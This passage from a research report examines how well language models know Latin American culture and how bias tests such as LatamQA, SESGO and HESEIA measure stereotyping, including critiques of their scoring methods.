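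Latin American culture received 1.3% of the culture tags. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) cites the figure as 1.6%. The difference hardly matters, since the paper puts the number of questions about Latin America at roughly ten.

To answer one MMLU question, a model must pick the false statement out of four about voting behaviour in the United States. One is about voters with a GED, an American certificate for people who didn't finish high school. A translator can put the question into perfect Spanish and explain the GED in a note, but it still tests knowledge of American elections. That knowledge is of limited use for explaining turnout in Argentina, Brazil or Peru, where voting is compulsory.

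Translated benchmarks have the advantage of asking the same questions in every language, so a difference between a model's scores in English and in Spanish must come from the language or from the translation. Native benchmarks lack this control. If a model scores 70% on Chilean exams and 80% on American ones, it may know less about Chile, or the Chilean exams may be harder.

Singh and colleagues built Global-MMLU, a test in 42 languages, to remove the errors that poor translation adds. For Spanish, professional translators corrected the output of Google Translate, and for Portuguese the team used a professional translation that OpenAI had commissioned. The test's 589,764 items are the same set of about 14,000 questions repeated in each language. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, Singh and colleagues state that the test keeps the original English-centred questions and adds no new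 ones about other cultures.

They recommend reporting separate scores for questions that depend on culture and those that don't, because models rank differently on each. Across 14 models, the ranking on culture-dependent questions differed from the full-sample ranking by an average of 5.7 rank changes, compared with 3.4 for the other questions. Part of this gap may be due to chance, which affects the culture-dependent group more because it is smaller, or to subject matter, since more than half of that group is humanities, while 45% of the other is science and mathematics. A high score on the culture-dependent questions also wouldn't help a Latin American user choose a model, because most of the culture they cover is American.

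*INCLUDE* (2025) criticizes translated tests in general for ignoring the regional knowledge of the places where people use the models, and it presents a test of regional knowledge instead. Native questions are harder to obtain than translated ones because somebody has to write or collect them in each country. Even La Leaderboard, a model ranking designed for the Spanish-speaking world, has native material in only 55% of its datasets (Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025).

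### What near-equal scores show

The best models no longer score much lower in Spanish and Portuguese than in English on translated tests, which should detect any large harm from scarce text. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each Claude model's score on Global-MMLU as a percentage of its score in English. An earlier version of the page gives the corresponding percentages for older models on another professional translation of MMLU.

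| Model | Spanish | Brazilian Portuguese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (earlier test) | 96.4 | 96.1 | 52.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (earlier test) | 98.2 | 97.8 | 79.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 87.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 93.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.5 |

If Claude Fable 5.2 answers 90% of the English questions correctly, a relative score of 99.8% means that it gets about 25 more of the 14,000 questions wrong in Spanish. That difference is too small to interpret, because Anthropic left out up to 1.7% of the questions behind each score, either because safety filters blocked them or because they went unanswered. The size of the improvement over the older models is also uncertain, because the translation and the test settings changed. But the smaller models, which cost less to use, also come within two percent of their English scores.

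OpenAI tests its models in a similar way. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* reports that the company had professionals translate MMLU into 13 languages to test GPT-5, its main model of 2025. The reasoning version matched its predecessor in Brazilian Portuguese and did slightly worse in Spanish. Anthropic added multilingual results to the safety and capability report for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026 and focused on languages with little data, which suggests it no longer regarded Spanish as the main problem.

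These results are strong evidence against one complaint, that leading models are much less accurate on school subjects in Spanish and Portuguese than in English. A student in Bogotá who asks a leading model about photosynthesis or probability in Spanish should get an answer roughly as accurate as a student in Boston gets in English. One would expect this if models carry knowledge from one language to another.

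But the percentages can't reveal a gap in knowledge about Latin America. The relative score is

relative score = (score in Spanish) ÷ (score in English) × 100

and both scores come from the same questions, almost none of which are about Latin America. A model could reach 100% by being equally ignorant of the region in both languages. When Karmim and colleagues asked models about Latin America and about Spain, both in Spanish, every model did worse on Latin America, so the lower scores can't be a matter of the language alone.

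Multiple-choice tests also don't measure how a model writes. The model only has to pick an option, so it loses no points if it would address an Argentine customer as *tú* rather than *vos*. Anthropic reports one figure for all Spanish, which can't show whether the model answers worse when a question is phrased the way a Honduran would phrase it. Anthropic also ran the tests at the highest reasoning setting, where the model works longest on each question, and the gap might be larger at a quicker setting.

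### Who votes and who writes

Some rankings are based on people's preferences rather than an answer key. On the website Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine the ranking. For open-ended tasks such as drafting a letter, this ranking measures quality by the voters' taste.

Zahra and colleagues sampled 600 conversations from a public collection of chats connected with the site. English accounted for 458 of them, or 76.3%, and Spanish for ten, or 1.7%. They compare this with an estimate that 7.9% of internet users are Spanish speakers, which is almost five times the Spanish share of the conversations. Because the sample had only ten Spanish conversations, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 3%, but even 3% is less than half the estimate. Their table has no row for Portuguese. They attribute the estimate of internet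 users to the International Telecommunication Union but list no publication from it.

The collection dates from 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots, so these percentages don't describe today's voters. They also count prompts by language, not votes. A Mexican programmer may write in English, and a Spanish prompt may come from Madrid or Miami. Chatbot Arena has since added a category for Spanish, as Grandury and colleagues note, so developers can now see which model Spanish-language users prefer, but not whether Peruvians and Spaniards prefer the same one.

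There is less evidence about who writes benchmarks. There seems to be no broad survey of where benchmark authors and annotators live, and Wei and colleagues don't say where OpenAI's trainers were. The institutions listed on the papers give a rough indication.

| Benchmark | Institutions listed | In Latin America |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 1 | 0 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 2 | 0 |
| Global-MMLU | 15 | 1 (Argentina) |
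| La Leaderboard | 13 | 3 (Argentina, Mexico, Uruguay) |
| LatamQA, the test by Karmim and colleagues | 6 | 5 (all in Chile) |

An author's institutional address doesn't show nationality, since Latin Americans work at many institutions abroad, and five papers are too few to represent the field. Still, the three general tests, the ones large developers use, have only one Latin American institution among them.

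Local authors can catch mistakes that others miss. Researchers at two US universities and one in Bangladesh audited SimpleQA, and a Colombian colleague would probably have noticed that a town founded in 1968 has no Spanish colonial record. But one local author can't represent a whole region. LatamQA covers 20 countries, and the sociologist who decided which Wikipedia categories were relevant to each country's culture may know some countries much better than others.

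## What models know about Latin American countries

LatamQA, which Karmim and colleagues published in March 2026, has more than 23,000 questions about 20 Latin American countries, far more than the general tests have about the region. It has 1,752 questions about Colombia, compared with the 128 that Zahra and colleagues counted in SimpleQA.

### From Wikipedia article to test question

The team started from Wikipedia's categories, which contain both articles and smaller categories. For each country, a program saved the articles in its culture category, such as *Cultura de Chile*, and in the categories inside it, down to the fifth level. A sociologist reviewed the main categories and removed those that had little to do with the country's culture, such as the one on the Spanish language in general and those listing people who had attended a particular school. That left 154,000 articles. The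 team used Wikipedia's data about each article to discard any that didn't concern the country.

Many of the remaining articles were not useful for questions about culture, so the team sorted 500 by hand into three classes. Positive articles explained something about a culture, such as the history of a football club's anthem and rivalries. Descriptive articles mostly listed details, such as players' transfer dates. Negative articles had no cultural content. The team then trained a classifier on these 500 articles to sort the rest. Of the articles the classifier labelled positive, 87.5% were positive and the others were descriptive.

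OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote the questions. It was instructed to pick the most widely recognised cultural element in each article and to use only facts from the text. Examples include "In which Mexican state is the *memela*, a dish made of maize dough, traditional?", "Which group do Chileans insult with the word *flaite*?" and "On which day of the month do Argentines and Uruguayans eat gnocchi?" (the 29th). The same model then wrote three wrong options for each question, for example by substituting another place or date from the article. A model that guesses every time therefore scores about 25%.

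Two experts rated 100 questions for their relevance to a country's symbols, social practices and collective memory, and judged 98 relevant to at least two of the three. The team also compared 100 answers with their articles and found no invented facts, though with a sample of that size the true error rate could still be up to about 3%.

Neither check covered the options marked wrong, some of which may be correct. The official answer to the *memela* question is Puebla, but people in Oaxaca also regard the *memela* as a traditional dish. If Oaxaca was among the options, a model could lose the point for a defensible answer. Another published example begins "According to the article", although the model is not given the article.

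The paper gives two totals, 26,213 and 23,499 questions, and the abstract of the published workshop version by Karmim and colleagues gives about 23,000. The counts for individual countries add up to about 30,000 because one article can belong to several countries.

### Higher scores on Spain

Karmim and colleagues collected questions about Spain in a similar way and tested ten models on both sets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the questions were asked in the country's own language.

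| Model | Brazil | Latin America, in Spanish | Spain | Spain's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.1 | 68.8 | 79.1 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 65.9 | 69.2 | 76.0 | 6.8 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 69.6 | 71.6 | 81.0 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 83.7 | 7.9 |
| Mistral-small | 77.0 | 78.5 | 84.3 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.0 | 81.5 | 88.0 | 6.5 |
| PatagonIA | 81.5 | 82.0 | 86.9 | 4.9 |
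| Mistral-medium | 82.6 | 83.9 | 87.1 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-large | 84.3 | 85.4 | 87.6 | 2.2 |
| LatamGPT (version of February 2026) | 28.0 | 48.3 | 37.8 | −10.5 |

Every model except LatamGPT scored higher on questions about Spain than on questions about Latin America. The scores for the early version of LatamGPT are a poor measure of its knowledge, because it followed the multiple-choice format only 73% of the time. Even on the questions about Latin America that it answered directly in Spanish, it got less than 64% right.

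Guessing makes the gap look smaller than it is. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its score in percent is 100k + 25(1 − k), so

k = (score − 25) ÷ 75

By this formula, Qwen2.5-14B knows 58% of the answers about Latin America and 72% of those about Spain, a difference of almost 14 points. For Mistral-large, the shares are 81% and 83%. These are probably overestimates because a model can often eliminate wrong options without knowing the right one, as *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) notes. That paper uses the same test, and two of its three researchers are from the LatamQA team.

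The gap arises because the models know less about Latin American culture, not because they handle Latin American Spanish poorly. When the team translated the questions into English, the same nine models still scored between 4.6 and 16 points higher on Spain.

PatagonIA, a Chilean model specialised in Chilean Spanish, also scored higher on questions about Spain than on those about Latin America. Karmim and colleagues write that it did not outperform GPT-4.1-mini or Mistral-medium, although their figures put it half a point ahead of GPT-4.1-mini on Latin America. A regional average is a poor test of this model because Chile accounts for only about a tenth of the Spanish-language questions. If PatagonIA's training had raised its score on Chile by ten points, its average would have risen by only about one.

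### Whether the questions about Spain are easier

Spain had so many more articles than the other countries that the team stopped at the third level of its categories instead of the fifth. Articles near the top of a category probably cover better-known subjects, such as flamenco rather than a single town's dance. In that case, models would score higher on Spain even if they knew equally well-known Peruvian subjects just as well.

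The mix of subjects also differs, with more articles about food and drink in the Spanish set, but this probably matters little. When Poulenard and colleagues sorted 5,848 of the Latin American questions by subject, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered 61.6% of the food questions correctly and 60.2% overall, so a set made up entirely of food questions would raise its score by only 1.4 points.

Spain's lead also varies by model. GPT-4.1-mini and Mistral-large scored almost the same on Spain, but Mistral-large was 3.9 points better on Latin America. One explanation is that Mistral used more training text from the region. Another is that larger models retain more facts that rarely appear in text, and the Latin American set has more of these. Spain's lead shrinks as Mistral's models get larger, from 5.8 points to 3.2 and then 2.2, which fits the second explanation.

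It would be better to match the two sets of questions by the share of a country's own people who can answer them than by how often each subject appears online. A dance that two million Peruvians know may appear on fewer web pages than one that a hundred thousand Spaniards know, so matching by online frequency would hide the problem that LatamQA is meant to measure.

BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge that Junho Myung and colleagues released in 2024, comes closer to this. They asked people in each country the same questions about daily life and used the replies as the answer key. Karmim and colleagues report that models also scored higher on Spain than on Mexico in BLEnD. The difference in category levels can't explain this result, because BLEnD doesn't depend on Wikipedia categories. However, the models of 2024 are now old, and a result for Mexico may not hold for Honduras or Bolivia.

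Together, the two tests make it likely that these models knew Spain better than Latin America, as the shares of web text would suggest. The size of the difference is much less certain, because nobody has measured how much harder LatamQA's Latin American questions are.

### Differences between countries

Karmim and colleagues found that most models did better on some Latin American countries than on others. The number of questions varies widely by country, so these differences are not all equally reliable.

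| Country | Questions | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 4,893 | 1.1 |
| Argentina | 4,243 | 1.2 |
| Colombia | 1,752 | 1.9 |
| Uruguay | 991 | 2.5 |
| Guatemala | 743 | 2.9 |
| Costa Rica | 467 | 3.6 |
| Honduras | 180 | 5.8 |

The margins are for a model that gets 80% of the questions right, and come from the usual formula for a 95% interval:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

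where p is the share of right answers and n the number of questions. A model that scores 80% on Honduras could really be anywhere between 74% and 86%. Mistral-medium did slightly better than Mistral-large on Costa Rica, Honduras and Ecuador, but chance could easily produce small reversals like these. On the largest countries other than Mexico, the scores rose consistently with the size of the Mistral model.

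Mexico and Argentina together account for nearly 40% of the country labels on the Spanish-language questions, so they weigh heavily in the regional score. Honduras accounts for less than 1%. Uruguay has a third more questions than Guatemala, despite having far fewer people.

A country with few Wikipedia articles can also look better known to models than it is. Wikipedia's volunteers tend to write about the most famous subjects first, so LatamQA's questions about such a country may be mostly easy. If volunteers wrote a thousand more articles about Honduran villages, festivals and musicians, a new version of LatamQA would include harder questions, and the models' scores on Honduras would probably fall.

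Brazil has the most questions of any country, with 6,075 in Portuguese. Leaving LatamGPT aside, every model scored 0.5 to 5 points lower on these than on the Spanish-language questions about Latin America. The two sets of questions come from different Wikipedias, so this doesn't prove that the models know Brazil less well.

### Asking in Spanish, Portuguese or English

Karmim and colleagues conclude that models do best in a culture's own language. Their results for Latin America in Spanish support this, since every model scored higher in Spanish than in English, by 0.7 to 4.7 points excluding LatamGPT. The results for Brazil are mixed, with Llama, Qwen3 and Kimi each scoring less than a point higher in English. Llama also scored 4.5 points higher in English for Spain.

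The team translated the questions into English by machine, which may explain part of the advantage of Spanish. A question about Mexico City slang loses some of its clues in English, and a mistranslated dish name can make a question impossible to answer.

Two other studies found the opposite. *CultureScope* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested knowledge of Spanish-speaking cultures, and GPT-4o got 87.5% right in English but 76.1% in Spanish. *MAKIEval* (2025) covered seven models, 13 languages and 19 countries and regions, and found that models tended to show more cultural awareness in English.

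For facts about Latin America, LatamQA is a better guide than CultureScope because it uses the same questions in English and Spanish, and its results give Spanish speakers no reason to switch to English. CultureScope does not show that they should switch either. Zhang and colleagues gathered facts from the web separately in each language and generated questions from them, so the English and Spanish questions differ. The English set could be easier, because English pages about Spanish-speaking countries often explain the basics to foreigners. Zhang and colleagues also treat the Spanish-speaking cultures as one, so their scores don't distinguish Peru from Spain.

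### Newer models and open questions

LatamQA's published scores don't include the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2. These models would probably score higher on questions about the region than the ones in the table. If Spain's lead in scores keeps shrinking as models grow, it may be close to zero for the largest ones, at least on topics important enough to have a Wikipedia article.

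High multiple-choice scores can also overstate how much a model can recall without answer options, which chatbot users don't usually provide. In June 2026, *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)* (Araujo, 2026) tested two newer but fairly small models on CHOCLO, a regional test without answer options. Google's Gemma 4 31B got 31.3% right and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B got 27.1%. CHOCLO's questions are different from LatamQA's and may be harder, so the missing options may not be the only reason for the low scores.

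### Looking up what a model doesn't know

Poulenard and colleagues tested how much Qwen2.5-3B improves when given passages from the Wikipedia articles on which LatamQA is based. For each question, a search program picked the five passages closest in meaning to the question and its options. The model's score rose from 60.2% to 93.4%. On a smaller set of questions about literature in Portuguese, it rose from 53.4% to 93.2%.

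The model could therefore interpret most of the questions and lacked only the facts to answer them. For a university or a small company, adding a search over regional documents may be a cheaper fix than training a new model.

The team also turned the articles into a network of short facts, each linking two things by a relation, such as a dish and the region it comes from. They then trained an extra component to pass the relevant part of the network to the model. This method scored 89.7% while using less than a third as much text per question. On food, it scored 93.0%, compared with 87.4% for the full passages.

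These results come from nearly ideal conditions, because every answer was in the collection and the program searched only articles on the right subject. On the open web, a model has to choose between sources. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) compared search engines with language models that can search the web, using questions about news events in Latin American countries. The researchers asked each question in English and in the local language and, where the model allowed it, set the user's location to the United States or to the country concerned. The models used less local and less diverse news than the search engines did. A model may therefore answer a question about a strike in Bolivia from foreign reports, even when Bolivian newspapers have covered the strike in more detail.

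The collection is also uneven. The articles Poulenard and colleagues used include 1,306 on music and only 140 on crafts, a difference they attribute to the interests of Wikipedia's editors rather than to the importance of the subjects. Knowledge that people pass on by speech or by working together is mostly missing, so LatamQA can't be used to test whether a model knows how a weaver in Ayacucho prepares her dyes unless an editor has described it.

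### Tone and irony

A model that knows facts about a country can still misread sarcasm about its politicians. *Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (Valverde-Rebaza, Rendón and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models understand political comments, using 1,354 social media posts about Mexico's 2024 elections. Three native Spanish speakers labelled each post positive, negative or neutral. They agreed unanimously on 849 posts and disagreed on the other 505.

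The team measured the models' success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses posts that belong in a class or includes posts that don't. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.88 on the posts where the annotators agreed and 0.44 on the rest. Two smaller open models, one from Meta and one from DeepSeek, each scored 0.76 and 0.39 on the same two groups. Giving the models a few labelled examples beforehand made little difference.

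The low scores on the disputed posts don't mean that the models understood them much worse than Mexicans would. At least one of the three annotators disagrees with any label such a post receives, so an average annotator would match the labels at most two thirds of the time. In another test, each model rewrote posts to reverse their sentiment and then classified its own rewrites. GPT-4.1-mini scored about 0.65 on rewrites of the undisputed posts, and the other two models scored about 0.3. A model may have scored low because it rewrote the posts badly, rather than because it misread the rewrites.

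Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues tested only small models and included no posts from outside Mexico or in another language. Their results show that political posts with unclear sentiment are difficult for these models, but not whether Mexican posts are harder for them than Spanish or American ones.

Mora-Reyes, Drewyor and Reyes-Angulo (2025), in *Advancing Equitable AI*, tried to measure how close models come to Latin American points of view. They took 54 questions from forums on the website Reddit, such as how corruption affects Latin American societies, and had 12 people from the region answer them. They then gave each of six models a score for "cultural expressiveness":

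CE = 0.3 × K + 0.3 × (1 − D) + 0.4 × M

K is the frequency of Latin American keywords in the model's answers, D is the difference in sentiment between the model's answers and the people's, and M is their similarity in meaning. Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023, came first with 0.62, and ChatGPT scored 0.48.

The formula is a poor measure of cultural understanding. All six models used the keywords more often than the people did, so the people would have scored lowest on that term. The sentiment term lowers the score of a calm, factual answer when the people wrote angrily about the subject. None of the three terms measures whether an answer is true. The comparison between models is also uneven. The team gave ChatGPT and Grok all the questions in one file, and their answers averaged about 20 words, while Zephyr's averaged 233.

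Mora-Reyes and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model Mistral-7B on the 54 questions and the people's answers, which raised its score from 0.49 to 0.70. If they tested it on the same questions, the score may have risen only because the model memorised the answers. Twelve people aged 18 to 35, nine of them men, are too few to represent the views of a whole region.

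## Stereotypes about Latin Americans in model answers

A model can know a country's food, music and history and still stereotype its people. Researchers often check for this by describing a scene with two people from different groups and asking the model which of them did something wrong. If the scene doesn't contain the answer, the model should say it can't tell. Alicia Parrish and colleagues released the best-known test of this kind, BBQ, in 2022. It uses stereotypes that are common in the United States.

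Those stereotypes only partly match Latin American ones. *SESGO* (Robles, Bernal and colleagues, 2025) points out that talk about Latin American migrants in the United States centres on illegal border crossing and poor English. In Colombia and Peru, the migrants are often Venezuelans, who speak the same language as their neighbours, and people accuse them of taking jobs, committing crimes and overusing public services. About 6.5 million Venezuelans have settled elsewhere in Latin America. BBQ's questions about national origin mostly concern people from Asia and the Middle East and cover themes such as food customs and terrorism. A model could therefore answer every BBQ question correctly and still name the Venezuelan in a story as the thief without evidence.

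### A test built from sayings and social media posts

SESGO (Spanish for "bias") is a test that Robles and colleagues, most of them at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, wrote for Latin America. It has 4,156 prompts in Spanish. About 40% are BBQ questions about stereotypes that exist in both the United States and Latin America, and the team wrote the rest.

| Category | Written for the region | Adapted from BBQ |
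|---|---|---|
| Racism | 744 | 574 |
| Gender | 18 | 666 |
| Social class | 408 | 402 |
| Xenophobia | 1,344 | 0 |

Many of the new prompts start from a popular saying, such as *Son pobres porque quieren* ("they're poor because they want to be") or *Indio comido, indio ido* ("Indian fed, Indian gone"), which implies that Indigenous people leave as soon as they have what they came for. For migrants, the team found 35 recurring claims in social media posts collected by El Barómetro, a project that monitors hostile talk about marginalised groups in the region.

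Each situation has an ambiguous version and a disambiguated one. In an invented example of the ambiguous version, a Venezuelan and a Peruvian are in a shop when a phone goes missing, and the model has to say who took it. It can choose the Venezuelan, the Peruvian or "unknown", and only "unknown" is right. The disambiguated version adds a fact that settles the answer, such as a camera recording of the Peruvian with the phone. Some questions are about positive traits instead, such as who behaved honestly. They help distinguish a model that is prejudiced against Venezuelans from one that chooses the Venezuelan for every question.

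Robles and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025. They describe the six as leading commercial models, but three are small open models: Llama 3.1 Instruct, an "uncensored" variant of it, and a reduced version of DeepSeek R1. The others are GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### What the score measures

SESGO combines how often a model is wrong with whom its mistakes harm:

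score = σ · √((1 − acc)² + (F(Target) − F(Other))²)

Here acc is the share of right answers. F(Target) is the share of answers that are wrong and disadvantage the marginalised group, and F(Other) is the share that are wrong and disadvantage the other group. The sign σ is positive if F(Target) is larger than F(Other) and negative if it is smaller. A model that answers every question correctly scores 0.

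To compare languages, the team gave the models the BBQ questions in English and in Spanish translation. On the ambiguous ones, Llama 3.1 Instruct had an accuracy of 0.449 in Spanish and 0.648 in English, and the difference between the two F values was 0.158 and 0.113. Its scores are therefore

Spanish: √(0.551² + 0.158²) = 0.573

English: √(0.352² + 0.113²) = 0.37

The score is about 1.5 times as high in Spanish as in English, and nearly all of the increase comes from accuracy. The score would be 0.56 with the Spanish accuracy and the English F difference, and 0.39 with the English accuracy and the Spanish F difference.

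Every wrong answer to an ambiguous question is a guess against one group or the other, so the two F values add up to 1 − acc. In Spanish, Llama guessed against the marginalised group on 35% of the questions and against the other group on 20%. In English, the figures were 23% and 12%. So 64% of its wrong guesses in Spanish went against the marginalised group, compared with 66% in English. Robles and colleagues write that the Llama models discriminate more strongly in Spanish when they answer wrongly, but these figures don't support that. A Spanish speaker would get more stereotyped answers from Llama than an English speaker would, because the model guesses more often in Spanish.

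A model that answered every ambiguous question by tossing a coin would favour neither group, but it would score 1 on SESGO, which looks like severe bias. BBQ's formula would give it 0. On ambiguous questions, that formula reduces to F(Target) − F(Other), so Llama's bias would be 0.158 in Spanish and 0.113 in English.

The sign of the score can also mislead. On the disambiguated questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored −0.145 in English and 0.095 in Spanish, which Robles and colleagues describe as a change in which group faces discrimination. But the F difference was only −0.001 in English and 0.010 in Spanish, so both scores come almost entirely from ordinary mistakes. At one setting, DeepSeek R1 got a perfect score of 0 with only 72% accuracy, because its F values were equal and the team apparently set the sign to zero.

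### Higher scores on migrants

On the full set of ambiguous prompts, all six models did worst on xenophobia.

| Model | Gender | Racism | Social class | Xenophobia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.006 | 0.050 | 0.069 | 0.514 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.510 | 0.530 | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3.1 uncensored | 0.390 | 0.524 | 0.595 | 0.907 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.087 | −0.224 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.037 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.285 |
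| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.206 | −0.085 | 0.200 | 0.431 |

In the paper, these figures are captioned as results for disambiguated prompts. The captions of the two tables by category appear to be swapped, since the figures match the results for ambiguous prompts everywhere else in the paper.

Each score also gives a range for how often the model guessed. The F difference can't be larger than 1 − acc, so the score must lie between 1 − acc and 1.41 times that. GPT-4o mini's 0.514 therefore means it guessed on between 36% and 51% of the ambiguous xenophobia prompts. It guessed on fewer than 1% of the gender prompts. DeepSeek R1's negative score means it guessed against the local person more often than against the migrant.

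Robles and colleagues suggest that the models did badly because American stereotypes about foreigners differ from Latin American ones. This is plausible, but unfamiliar local content can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o mini scored only 0.050 on racism even though more than half of the racism prompts are also new and many use Latin American sayings. The xenophobia prompts come from hostile posts, which may make their scenes more suggestive than scenes based on proverbs. Developers may also have trained their models to be more careful about race than about nationality.

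### Whether safeguards built in English work in Spanish

OpenAI wrote in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that it had designed and tested its safety measures mostly in English and from an American point of view. SESGO's best-known conclusion is that such measures don't carry over well to Spanish. The results on the matched questions are more mixed. The table shows the absolute value of each score.

| Model | Ambiguous, Spanish | Ambiguous, English | Disambiguated, Spanish | Disambiguated, English |
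|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.042 | 0.081 | 0.058 | 0.087 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.573 | 0.369 | 0.088 | 0.166 |
| Llama 3.1 uncensored | 0.509 | 0.313 | 0.103 | 0.144 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.197 | 0.256 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.033 | 0.049 | 0.095 | 0.145 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.182 | 0.132 | 0.229 | 0.299 |

On the ambiguous questions, four of the six models did worse in Spanish, although the paper's text gives the number as three and its discussion section reports that scores "consistently increase" in Spanish. On the disambiguated questions, all six did better in Spanish.

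A weaker tendency to answer "unknown" in Spanish would explain both results for the two Llama models, DeepSeek and Claude. They would do worse when "unknown" is the right answer and better when the text contains the answer. Their tendency to withhold judgement seems to have carried over only partly to Spanish. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash did better in Spanish on both kinds of question, so their results show no sign of this problem.

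Later papers have dropped these qualifications. *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Potes Velasco, Pérez Ladino and colleagues, 2026) cites SESGO for the unqualified claim that English methods of reducing bias do not transfer to Spanish. The study is a pilot that uses 30 prompts to examine whether a model internally registers that a user is Colombian, and it does not test that claim.

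SESGO better supports a different claim, that translated tests make models look safer than they are. On ambiguous prompts, every model scored worse on the full set than on the translated BBQ questions alone. GPT-4o mini scored 0.042 on the translated questions and 0.196 on the full set, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.033 and 0.110. Much of the increase probably comes from the xenophobia prompts, which make up a third of the full set and have no counterpart in the translated questions.

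Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, avoided translation by collecting 12,000 Reddit posts that people had written in English, Spanish, French or German. Half of the Spanish posts came from Mexican communities and half from communities in Spain. Each post contained a stereotype about gender, race or religion. Sun blanked out the group and had six models choose ten times between two groups to fill the gap. The score is

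B = 2 · |X − 5| ÷ 10

where X is the number of times, out of ten, that the model chose the stereotyped group. An even split gives 0, and the same choice every time gives 1.

Models averaged 0.315 on Spanish posts and 0.250 on English ones. Among the Spanish posts, they averaged 0.329 on those from Mexico and 0.301 on those from Spain, a difference of about one-seventh of a choice in every ten. Because the formula ignores direction, a model that always chose against the stereotype would also score 1. Someone answering by coin toss would average 0.246, since ten tosses seldom split evenly, and GPT-4o averaged almost the same on the Mexican posts, 0.244. The posts also differ in topic and wording between countries, so Sun's results don't establish whether models are more prejudiced in Spanish, or about Mexicans. The models tested are also as old as SESGO's.

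### Stereotypes written down in classrooms

Robles and colleagues took their stereotypes from books, newspapers and social media, while a group at the Universidad Nacional de Córdoba in Argentina and the foundation Vía Libre asked people directly. The group's work began with EDIA, a tool that Laura Alonso Alemany and colleagues built so that people without programming skills could look for bias in language models. A user types two or more sentences that differ in one detail, such as "A teacher from Buenos Aires is rich" and "A teacher from Buenos Aires is poor", and EDIA ranks them by the probability a language model assigns to each.

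*HESEIA* (Ivetta, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 training course for secondary school teachers in which the group used EDIA. The course involved 370 teachers, and those who finished taught lessons on the subject to 5,370 students. The teachers and students wrote 45,416 sentences, which are now a public dataset. Students wrote theirs in ordinary lessons. In a music class, for example, one wrote that *cuarteto*, Córdoba's popular dance music, is for uneducated people. Another sentence is a question about how someone poor and from Venezuela has never been to jail.

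The team then asked four models whether each sentence expressed a stereotype. When a model said yes, they asked it separately whether it agreed with the sentence. The table compares the results with those for a Spanish version of CrowS-Pairs, an older American collection. "Not rejected" means the model agreed or said it didn't know.

| Model | HESEIA: not recognised (%) | CrowS-Pairs: not recognised (%) | HESEIA: not rejected (%) | CrowS-Pairs: not rejected (%) |
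|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.8 | 32.9 | 44.2 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.6 | 22.0 | 57.1 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 45.1 | 22.9 | 16.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.3 | 15.6 | 96.7 | 92.8 |

The team concludes that current models are more familiar with stereotypes from other parts of the world. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that HESEIA pairs stereotypes with their opposites but doesn't mark which is which. A model that sees no stereotype in "If you are rich and from Brazil you should be a lawyer" may be right, but the test counts this as a failure. A friend or relative of each teacher also looked for biases in the material, but people from other communities didn't check it. Most of the teachers came from Córdoba and the surrounding area, so HESEIA mainly describes how people in one part of Argentina see their neighbours.

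### Collecting stereotypes across 15 countries

The group's next dataset covers more of the region. For *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2026) gathered 4,789 associations between a nationality and an attribute from 83 people in 15 countries, nearly all of them Latin American. They collected some at a workshop during Khipu 2025, an AI conference, and others online at a hackathon run by the volunteer network SomosNLP.

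In LACES, the examples shown depend on the participant and on what others have already entered. In most earlier projects, everyone saw the same examples, so they tended to write down the same famous stereotypes. A LACES participant first sees a pair, such as Brazil and "make strangers feel like family", and rates from 1 to 5 how well known the association is in their region. They can then add another nationality for the same attribute, or another attribute for the same nationality. Others can rate the new pairs immediately. A program picks the next pair at random, but favours pairs about the participant's own country or nearby ones, pairs with fewer than three ratings, and pairs from the current session. The first examples came from HESEIA.

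The team compared the attributes in six bias datasets and counted an attribute as unique if it had no close match in the other five. LACES had the highest proportion of unique attributes, at 29.7%, compared with 27.8% for HESEIA and 15.4% for BBQ. Its lead over HESEIA is small, but LACES took about 300 hours of participants' time and HESEIA more than 8,500. However, the main purpose of the HESEIA course was to teach people about bias, and creating the dataset was secondary, so the difference in hours doesn't reflect only the efficiency of the two methods.

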